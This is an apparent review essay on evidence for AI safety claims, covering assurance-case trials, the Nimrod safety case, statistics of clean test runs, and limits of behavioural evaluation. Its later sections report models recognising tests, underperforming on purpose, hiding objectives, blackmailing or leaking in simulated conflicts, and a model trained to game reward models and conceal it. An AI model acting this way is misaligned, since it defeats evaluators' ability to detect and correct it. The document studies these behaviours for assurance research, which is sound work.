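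The researchers tried this on two tools. One, for tagging business documents, was at a large private firm that had already shut it down. The other, for allocating housing assistance, was at a public agency that was still testing it. They interviewed 11 people and found problems that a test of the model would probably have missed. One designer of the tagging tool described "building something that no one was asking for". Its intended users had little say at the start, received it badly and never got a deployed version. At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out. Because of staff turnover on both projects, nobody could answer some questions about early decisions.

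Some interviewees, especially those without a technical background, struggled with the questions. One end user at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.

The team then gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy to learn. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three warned that assessors could make mistakes or judge the same evidence differently. An expert at a car company said they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

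Kim and colleagues rightly call their evidence exploratory. They developed the grading scheme partly from interviews about the tagging tool and then applied it to the same tool, so that trial was unlikely to show that the scheme missed something important. They also collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. The trials did not really test the half of the framework that is about outcomes. Even so, most comparable tools have less supporting evidence. The paper cites a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no empirical evidence that they were usable or effective.

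### An assurance case for simulated airspace

A third project, Project Bluebird, started from an explicit argument. This partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter has built a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulation based on real flight data, and uses it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe an assurance case for the twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*. They wrote the case on the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source tool based on GSN.

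The top claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Six context entries define the terms, including which airspace and which uses. The argument then follows the data through four stages:

1. The stored data match what happened in the real airspace.
2. The simulation can replay those data accurately.
3. Its predictions of where aircraft will go match the replay.
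4. The AI agents that rely on it are accurate enough.

Each stage uses the previous one as its standard of truth, which makes errors easier to trace. If a predicted flight path is wrong, the team can check whether the error came from the prediction model or was already in the replay. But a good result at stage 3 provides little assurance if stage 1 fails.

Writing the argument down exposed many gaps. The twin can't yet represent holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. The records sometimes list "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team corrects for this by using radar data to see when the pilot began to descend. Language models also generate some of the training scenarios, and each model needs its own claim and evidence, so replacing a model with a newer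 one means preparing both again.

Keane and colleagues describe the assurance case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. They do not yet claim that the twin is assured. The case covers accuracy and fidelity but leaves out safety, security and ethics, because the twin is currently a research tool. The project is a good example of an assurance case helping developers find weaknesses in their own system, but it doesn't yet show whether such a case would help a regulator make a better decision.

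### How well language models review a case

The hospital and airspace examples both depended on scarce experts. If language models could review assurance cases well, outside scrutiny would be much cheaper. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four models review four published cases against four criteria, ranging from whether the structure is correct to whether the argument survives criticism. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. They concluded overall that human reviewers remain necessary.

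The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), and their averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they hardly agreed on individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. This measure counts a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, so it somewhat exaggerates the problem. Still, a developer could not have learned much from any one model's score.

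The written comments were better. A co-author rated them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, averaged 2.92 with a plain prompt and 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. Even then, its comments scored about 3 for usefulness on most criteria. The models' comments often listed information as missing when it was in documents the models had not been given.

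One of the cases, for a medical infusion pump, used the label G3 for two different goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither goal had supporting evidence, although one of them did. GPT-4.1 listed all the duplicate labels.

The study had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so the share that the models found is unknown. A repeat with newer models would need cases with known flaws. One person also rated all 960 reviews, after agreeing guidelines with a colleague.

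### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this have little reason to look hard for dangers. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as an exercise in documentation instead of analysis. It also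 quotes Lord Cullen, whose inquiry had brought safety cases to the offshore oil industry, as saying they were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk".

Critics and supporters of safety cases both cite the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture" and says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. But the report's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, calls the safety case the best opportunity to catch the design flaws. It concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for air-to-air refuelling, and that the aircraft would not have been lost.

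Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises a proposal to replace them with shorter "Risk Cases", which organisations would write mostly themselves. That December, Haddon-Cave noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry also set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator.

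### Leveson's criticism and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made the best-known general criticism of safety cases, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People writing a safety case have to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and explain away evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The problem can spread to regulators. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when regulators should be their adversaries.

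The Nimrod fits this description closely. The "safe anyway" assumption came first and the document followed.

One reply is that the bias has little to do with safety cases. In the same discussion, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin asked why the representatives who check designs in civil aviation don't suffer from it "in spades". Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors in safety-case regimes show no systematic bias. These are impressions from experienced people, not measurements. If the two regimes do lead to the same arguments and the same kind of assessment, it is also less clear what safety cases add.

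A more constructive reply to Leveson is to change the task, as Assurance 2.0 does by using defeaters and having a separate team write a countercase. This gives someone a reason to look for hazards like the Nimrod's duct, and is much better than telling authors to be objective. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so nominal outside involvement is not enough. The challengers need access to the system, time to study it and no stake in its approval. They also need to be willing to question what everyone else takes for granted, which in the Nimrod's case was that 30 years of successful flights showed the aircraft was safe.

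### Whether assurance reduces harm

No one has shown that defeaters or countercases lead to better decisions, and the evidence for assurance cases in general is little stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reviewed that evidence in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and found almost no serious research into whether safety cases are worth their cost. All three work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They consider the worry about confirmation bias credible but reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project.

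The main study the York researchers found, by Rinehart and colleagues, collected seven claims that people make for assurance cases, for example that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Its evidence came from published literature, very little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but an engineer who has written one can't know what would have happened without it. The York researchers call reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully "little more than detailed anecdotes".

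They argue that safety cases should be judged against the alternatives, because money spent on a safety case usually comes from some other safety activity. For the Nimrod, that means asking what engineers could have found by spending the same £400,000 and four years on something else. Some researchers think that detailed, prescriptive standards would be a better use of the effort. Such comparisons are hard to make because few safety cases are public, companies can't easily share data, and no manager is likely to pay for assuring the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results.

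The AI trials have the same limits, though they are decent evidence that outsiders can test a real application in a few weeks at modest cost, and that the main obstacles are getting test data, access and experts' time. They also show that assurance can uncover real problems. At Changi General Hospital, for example, some of the correct recommendations were based on wrongly extracted facts. None of the trials had a comparison group or reported how often the systems caused harm afterwards. The organisations in the Singapore pilot also volunteered, and those that volunteer for testing may well be more careful than average. Kim and colleagues say a proper test of their framework would require a randomised study that follows organisations for years and compares those using it with those using other approaches or their existing practices.

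A smaller experiment could test Leveson's criticism much sooner. Researchers could plant known flaws in several assurance cases and give half of the reviewers a countercase written by a team that does not know where the flaws are. They could then compare how often each half wrongly approves the system. This would measure reviewers' decisions rather than accidents, but it would at least show whether a countercase helps reviewers notice what the authors missed.

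## What theory says about proving that something is absent

Most of the organisations in the Singapore pilot wanted to know how often an application went wrong. But a developer who claims that a model has no dangerous ability, or no hidden objective, has to show that something never happens, and clean test results can fail to show this for two reasons. The first is sampling, because a rare failure may not come up during the tests. The second is identification. If a model with the ability or objective would produce the same results as a model without it, the developer can't tell from the results which one they have. Running more tests helps only with sampling.

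### How much a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone asks for one, independently of its other answers. The chance that n requests produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the rate after a clean run:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, because a chatbot with a higher rate would give at least one harmful answer in more than 95% of 300-trial runs. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely a low rate was beforehand.

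| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers per million requests at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

So a chatbot could pass 30,000 tests and still give about 100 harmful answers to the next million people who ask.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer sets a threshold, such as 1%, and starts from the assumption that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least that often. The developer can reject this assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely. With a 1% threshold and the usual 5% error rate, a model passes a 300-trial test only if it never succeeds. A model with a true success rate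 of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 74% chance of passing. A 473-trial test allows one success, and the same model would pass it 92% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which testers check results as they come in and stop once they have enough evidence. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the ability is absent. Testers still can't stop before the 299th trial, because a model right at the 1% threshold gets through 298 trials without a success slightly more than 5% of the time.

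Testing for several abilities requires more trials for each one. If a developer tests for ten abilities and accepts a 5% error rate on each, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent can reach 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each ability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

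How strongly a clean run, meaning a test with no harmful answers, supports a claim of improvement depends on how common the harm was to begin with. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a developer who runs AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers. If the claimed fall is from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a clean run is about 14 times as likely if the claim is true than if nothing changed, which is strong evidence. If it is from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test claims about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

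Kaur adds that, at the higher of these rates, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer would. This is a weaker defence of benchmarks than it may seem, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 requests, so even one harmful answer would count in favour of the lower rate.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Aircraft control software may need to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such a program would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running one copy would have to wait more than a million years to see a single failure, or 114 years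 if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

An alternative is to combine less reliable parts. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 flights would both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion, if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli found no good way to justify independence, because experiments can't confirm it at such low failure rates and the arguments for assuming it are too weak. AI developers who add a separate filter to a model's own refusals have the same difficulty, since a cleverly worded request may get past both.

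Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and showed how quickly the returns from testing diminish. Their data came from a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

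A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it didn't. This is a problem for AI developers, who often retrain a model after it fails a test.

These reliability targets are so strict because of the scale of use. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 notes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such high reliability.

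AI developers have one advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once and faster than people would use it. Butler and Finelli found that statistical testing becomes feasible when testers can work much faster than real time, but they also noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Developers can manage to grade 30,000 short chatbot replies, but probably not 30,000 attempts at a hacking task that would take an expert a week.

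### When the bound does not apply

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from real use. Tests of AI models often break both assumptions.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow. Suppose it snows on 1 in 1,000 test drives, but the buyer drives in snow every day. There is a 90% chance that 100 test drives include no snow at all, so testers who see no crashes in those drives have almost no way to tell a car that is safe in snow from one that always crashes in it. Srivastava proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate the buyer's risk from the test results. With these numbers, every method is off by at least 23 percentage points, on average, for one of those two cars. The testers would need 2,996 drives just to have a 95% chance of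 driving in snow once.

Testers who think of snow can test in it, so the limit matters most for conditions that nobody thought of. Kaur points out more generally that a test that finds no harm sets no upper bound on the rate of harm in use unless some further assumption links the test prompts to real ones. Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, though, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks.

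Test prompts are also rarely independent, because testers often write a few templates and then vary the wording. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean run of 300 prompts is then worth about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.3%. The correction is only approximate, but correlation always weakens a clean result.

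Kaur found a real example in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, took five responses to each and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, a rate of about 1.2% per prompt. Users experience the rate per response, which nobody outside the company can work out because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Similarly, an expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

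A limited set of tests can establish some broad claims. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski work out when testers can certify performance across a whole family of environments and how many tests they need, which depends on how much the environments differ. The claim that a model would never help someone build a weapon is harder to test, because it requires the model to follow a rule on every input. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that testing outputs can't settle claims of this kind in general, even for logic circuits of limited size. A circuit can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input.

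### When more tests cannot help

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The developer runs a test that a model without a hidden objective always passes. If a model with one would fail half the time, a pass changes the probability to:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

If a model with a hidden objective would also always pass, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the answer is 10%, the same as the developer's starting estimate.

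| Chance that each test would expose the objective | Probability of a hidden objective after one pass | After ten passes on independent tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% |

The large effect of repeated testing in the bottom row depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that the 10% is split evenly between a careless model, which each test would catch half the time, and a careful model, which recognises every test and passes it. Ten passes nearly rule out the careless model but are no evidence against the careful one. The probability of a hidden objective falls to about 5.3% and would stay there however many more tests the model passed.

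The strength of a clean result also depends on how often the test gives false alarms. If 10% of models have a hidden objective, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, a model that isn't flagged has a 1.2% chance of having one. If the test flags 85% of the others, that chance is 6.9%. If it flags 90% of them, the chance is still 10%, so a clean result provides no evidence. This is why Kaur rejects attack success rates as a measure of a red-teaming method's quality. They leave out how often the method would also succeed against an acceptable model.

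To estimate the 90%, testers need models they know to have a hidden objective. In practice, these are mostly models in which researchers planted one, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the identification problem as a theorem. It assumes that testers see only a limited set of situations, that a model can react to signs that it is in a test, and that two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Both models would then produce any given test record with the same probability, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart. The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility, and the theorem does not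 establish whether any real model meets the conditions.

The same paper also shows, more hopefully, that the harder it is to tell a test from real use, the less a model's behaviour can differ between them. In a simple version, suppose that half of all conversations are tests, and that the best possible guess from all the information available to the model is right 55% of the time. Then no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the difference were larger, anyone could beat 55% by guessing "real use" whenever the behaviour appeared and "test" otherwise.

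Realistic tests are therefore worth having, but a gap of 10 percentage points is very large for a catastrophic failure. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would require that the best guess about whether a case is a test be right no more than 50.005% of the time. Models that remark on being evaluated, as Apollo Research found with Claude 4.6, are far from meeting that requirement.

### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build a broader argument on this problem. They call a safety claim "fragile" if either of two things is true:

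- An independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions.
- The evidence is of a kind that doesn't support the step from the evidence to the claim.

A fragile claim may still be true. The bank's claim that its loan model is fair would be fragile under the first condition if the regulator had no access to the model or the test data, even if the measured gap between groups was correct.

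The paper's central distinction is between decomposable claims, which split into parts that a defined measurement can settle, and claims that a hidden property is absent:

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from the model's internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on bias or on loss of robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
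| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

The identification argument explains the bottom two rows. Based on an inventory of 21 laws and other instruments, Seth and Sankarapu think laws increasingly call for evidence of such absences. They propose a pilot that would add internal evidence to outside evaluations.

The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, which is the absence claim developers make most often. Elsewhere, the paper treats narrow limits on capability as decomposable, but puts limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that behavioural evidence can't support. Narrow and catastrophic capabilities differ in how bad the consequences would be, which affects how much evidence a claim needs but not what kind of evidence could support it.

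One objection is that good behavioural tests combined with safety cases are enough, because they give probabilities that regulators can act on, as in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for decomposable claims. For hidden objectives, they reply that tests provide evidence only about what a model does in the test environment. Aviation and medical regulators also know much more about how the products they oversee fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which those products operate.

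The reply is reasonable, but the comparison with aviation is weaker than either side suggests. Butler and Finelli's figures show that testing alone couldn't establish the reliability of flight software either, so the objection is right that a regulator can accept a product without proof from testing. But aviation regulators also rely on careful design and a long track record, and AI developers can't yet offer much of either.

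Seth and Sankarapu list three developments over the next two or three years that would change their view:

1. Evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without using internal evidence.
2. Pilots show that internal evidence is no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.
3. Oversight bodies routinely accept evidence about a developer's processes as sufficient for claims that catastrophic risks are absent.

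Position papers rarely include such a list, and it is welcome, but only the first item tests the argument. Even if evaluators repeatedly found hidden objectives, their results would need to be compared with known cases, because nobody can count the objectives they missed. The second item would undermine the proposed remedy but make the original problem worse. The third would show only that officials accept the evidence, as British officials accepted the flawed Nimrod safety case.

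### Whether the argument proves too much

Taken literally, the identification argument would rule out almost every claim about how a system behaves in use. A loan model that treated men and women equally only when it recognised a fairness test would produce the same test results as a fair one. Yet Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural evidence is sufficient for claims about bias.

They are probably right about the loan model, but logic alone doesn't explain why. An ordinary classifier has no known tendency to recognise tests, and nobody has a reason to build one in unless the bank is cheating. Advanced language models sometimes recognise tests, and some have deliberately done badly on them. Whether behavioural evidence is enough therefore depends on how likely the system is to behave differently when tested. A bias test on an advanced language model could have the same weakness as a test for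 hidden objectives.

The argument also applies only to models that hide the property perfectly, and real tests sometimes expose bad behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with those of a simulated company. If a test has some chance of exposing a hidden objective and rarely raises a false alarm, a clean result is some evidence that the objective is absent. Consistent with this, Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioural evidence on hidden objectives as "weak" rather than worthless.

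The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for evidence in general, though not for proof. How strongly a clean result suggests that a property is absent depends on how likely the test was to expose it, and nobody can measure that likelihood well for an advanced model that might be hiding something. If the estimated probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 5%, that may be enough for a developer deciding which of two models to examine first, but it would not justify telling a regulator that the objective is absent.

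Internal evidence can have the same problem. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, might miss an objective that the model represents in an unexpected way. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, and they suggest combining several methods and checking whether the results agree. That helps to the extent that the methods would fail for different reasons, which also has to be shown.

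### What an inability claim has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what an inability claim takes for granted. Developers usually list the ways in which a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each one and try to get the model to complete the tasks. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. This works only if three assumptions hold:

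1. **All threat routes are known.** Any way in which the model could cause the harm is on the developer's list.
2. **The proxy tasks are valid.** A model that could follow one of these routes could also complete the proxy task for it.
3. **Elicitation is adequate.** A model that could complete a proxy task would have done so in testing.

If all three are true and the model fails every task, then the model can't cause the harm. That conclusion may be false if any one of the three is false, even if every test result is accurate.

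Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the assumptions are much easier to defend for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own:

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All threat routes known | Possible if testers can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
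| Valid proxy tasks | Possible if testers understand the threats as well as attackers do | Unclear how, because the model may succeed in ways that don't need the skills tested |
| Adequate elicitation | Possible if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because testers must get close to the model's true limit, and it may underperform on purpose |

For misuse, testers only have to find more of what the model can do than attackers would, not all of it. A developer can give its testers a version without safety training and let them train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished model. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. It is also doubtful against a government with large resources and secret expertise.

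*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a companion paper, best illustrates the third assumption. It describes how GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then connected the same model to better supporting software, and the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

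This also shows that the 3/n bound applies only to the setup tested. If a weaker setup had failed 300 times in a row, the 1% bound would have been correct for that setup, but it would not have covered an attacker with better software. Testers can reduce this problem by training the model on examples of the dangerous task. They can't do this for a type of attack that no human has discovered, because they have no examples of it.

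The second assumption, that any dangerous model could complete the proxy task, is safer when the task is easier. But harmless models will complete an easy task too, and then the developer has no failure to use as evidence that they are harmless. As models improve, developers need harder tasks, and it is less certain that every dangerous model could complete those.

Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers often test for precursor abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, so that they have time to react. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this requires that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, that they appear early enough, and that developers test often enough to catch them. Nobody can yet show that any particular precursor will come first, or how long the gap will be.

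The same three assumptions are a problem in later work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists possible defeaters for an argument that AI agents lack the stealth to cause harm under oversight. One is that an agent may use strategies with no human equivalent. Another is that two supporting claims rely on the same proxy method, so they aren't independent. A third, which the paper marks as open and serious, is that tools, memory and accumulated context may give an agent a stealth ability that the tested model lacked.

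Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and to have outside experts review both. They say development should stop if the reasons are inadequate. They would still run the tests in that case, because a model's success on a test would at least show that it has the ability.

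## Experiments on finding hidden abilities and objectives

An inability claim depends on the assumption that a model able to do a dangerous task would have done it in testing. Researchers can check this assumption by retesting the model with more effort and measuring how far its score rises. They also plant hidden objectives in models, ask auditors to look for them, and count how often the auditors find them.

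### How far scores rise with more effort

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five difficult benchmarks. They let each model use far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than usual, summarised its earlier work when it ran out of room, and let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved.

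| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
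| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains come from the same runs, so they can't be added together. They are also averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

Testers have no standard correction for a low score, because the effect of a larger budget varies. A budget 78 times the usual size added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, while one 625 times the usual size added almost nothing on HealthBench. Testers can instead plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. In the researchers' earlier set of hacking tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, scores were still rising for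 all ten models. A failure on one of those tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

A flat curve is better evidence, but only about the kind of effort the testers made. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques and describe the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the model's score by 25.2 points with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and by 9.3 points without it. The relevant figure depends on the type of harm. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's advice on a long laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

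*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists proper elicitation as one of the conditions for a valid result. It also describes a common shortcut, comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget, so a comparison at a small budget can understate the difference between the two models.

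The Forum's most direct method is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a realistic sequence of steps with or without the model's help. The developer then doesn't have to assume that one particular skill is the bottleneck, but the result still depends on how well the novices use the model.

Extra effort of this kind can't be relied on if the model isn't trying, and models can underperform on purpose.

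### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the frontier models performed well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability of more than 83% that the transcripts came from tests. That average means little by itself, since a model that called every transcript a test would also have a high average. The models' ability to tell tests from real use is more worrying. But the models were asked directly, so this doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

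Developers also look for unprompted remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam made such remarks in safety evaluations with how often it made them in real use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it didn't recognise one.

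Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make the tests more realistic. They had GPT-5 and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a version of Opus 4.5 from before its release) each play a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

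They then checked the simulation's realism separately from the sabotage. They took real Claude Code sessions from the UK's AI Security Institute, reran the same tasks in the simulation, and asked the Claude models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most were at or below chance. But on the sabotage scenarios, all of them picked out the test more often than not. The models often cited how sensitive and high-stakes the task was.

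Better simulation doesn't solve that problem, because the task itself can make the model suspect a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the model does the same kind of task in real use, since it would be just as likely to suspect a test there. Few models have been used for such sensitive tasks so far.

The researchers found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, and people who reviewed a subset concluded that they were all false alarms. Without written reasoning, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With written reasoning, the rates rose to 17.1% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

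This is some evidence that the four models don't readily sabotage research, but it is hard to say how much. The study didn't include a model deliberately trained to sabotage research, so it doesn't show how often the method would catch one. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also refused many of the safety research tasks, and those refusals don't show whether the models would have secretly sabotaged the work. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't get caught.

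### Auditing models with a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks ran an auditing game with a known answer. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, and not to confess this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

Three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

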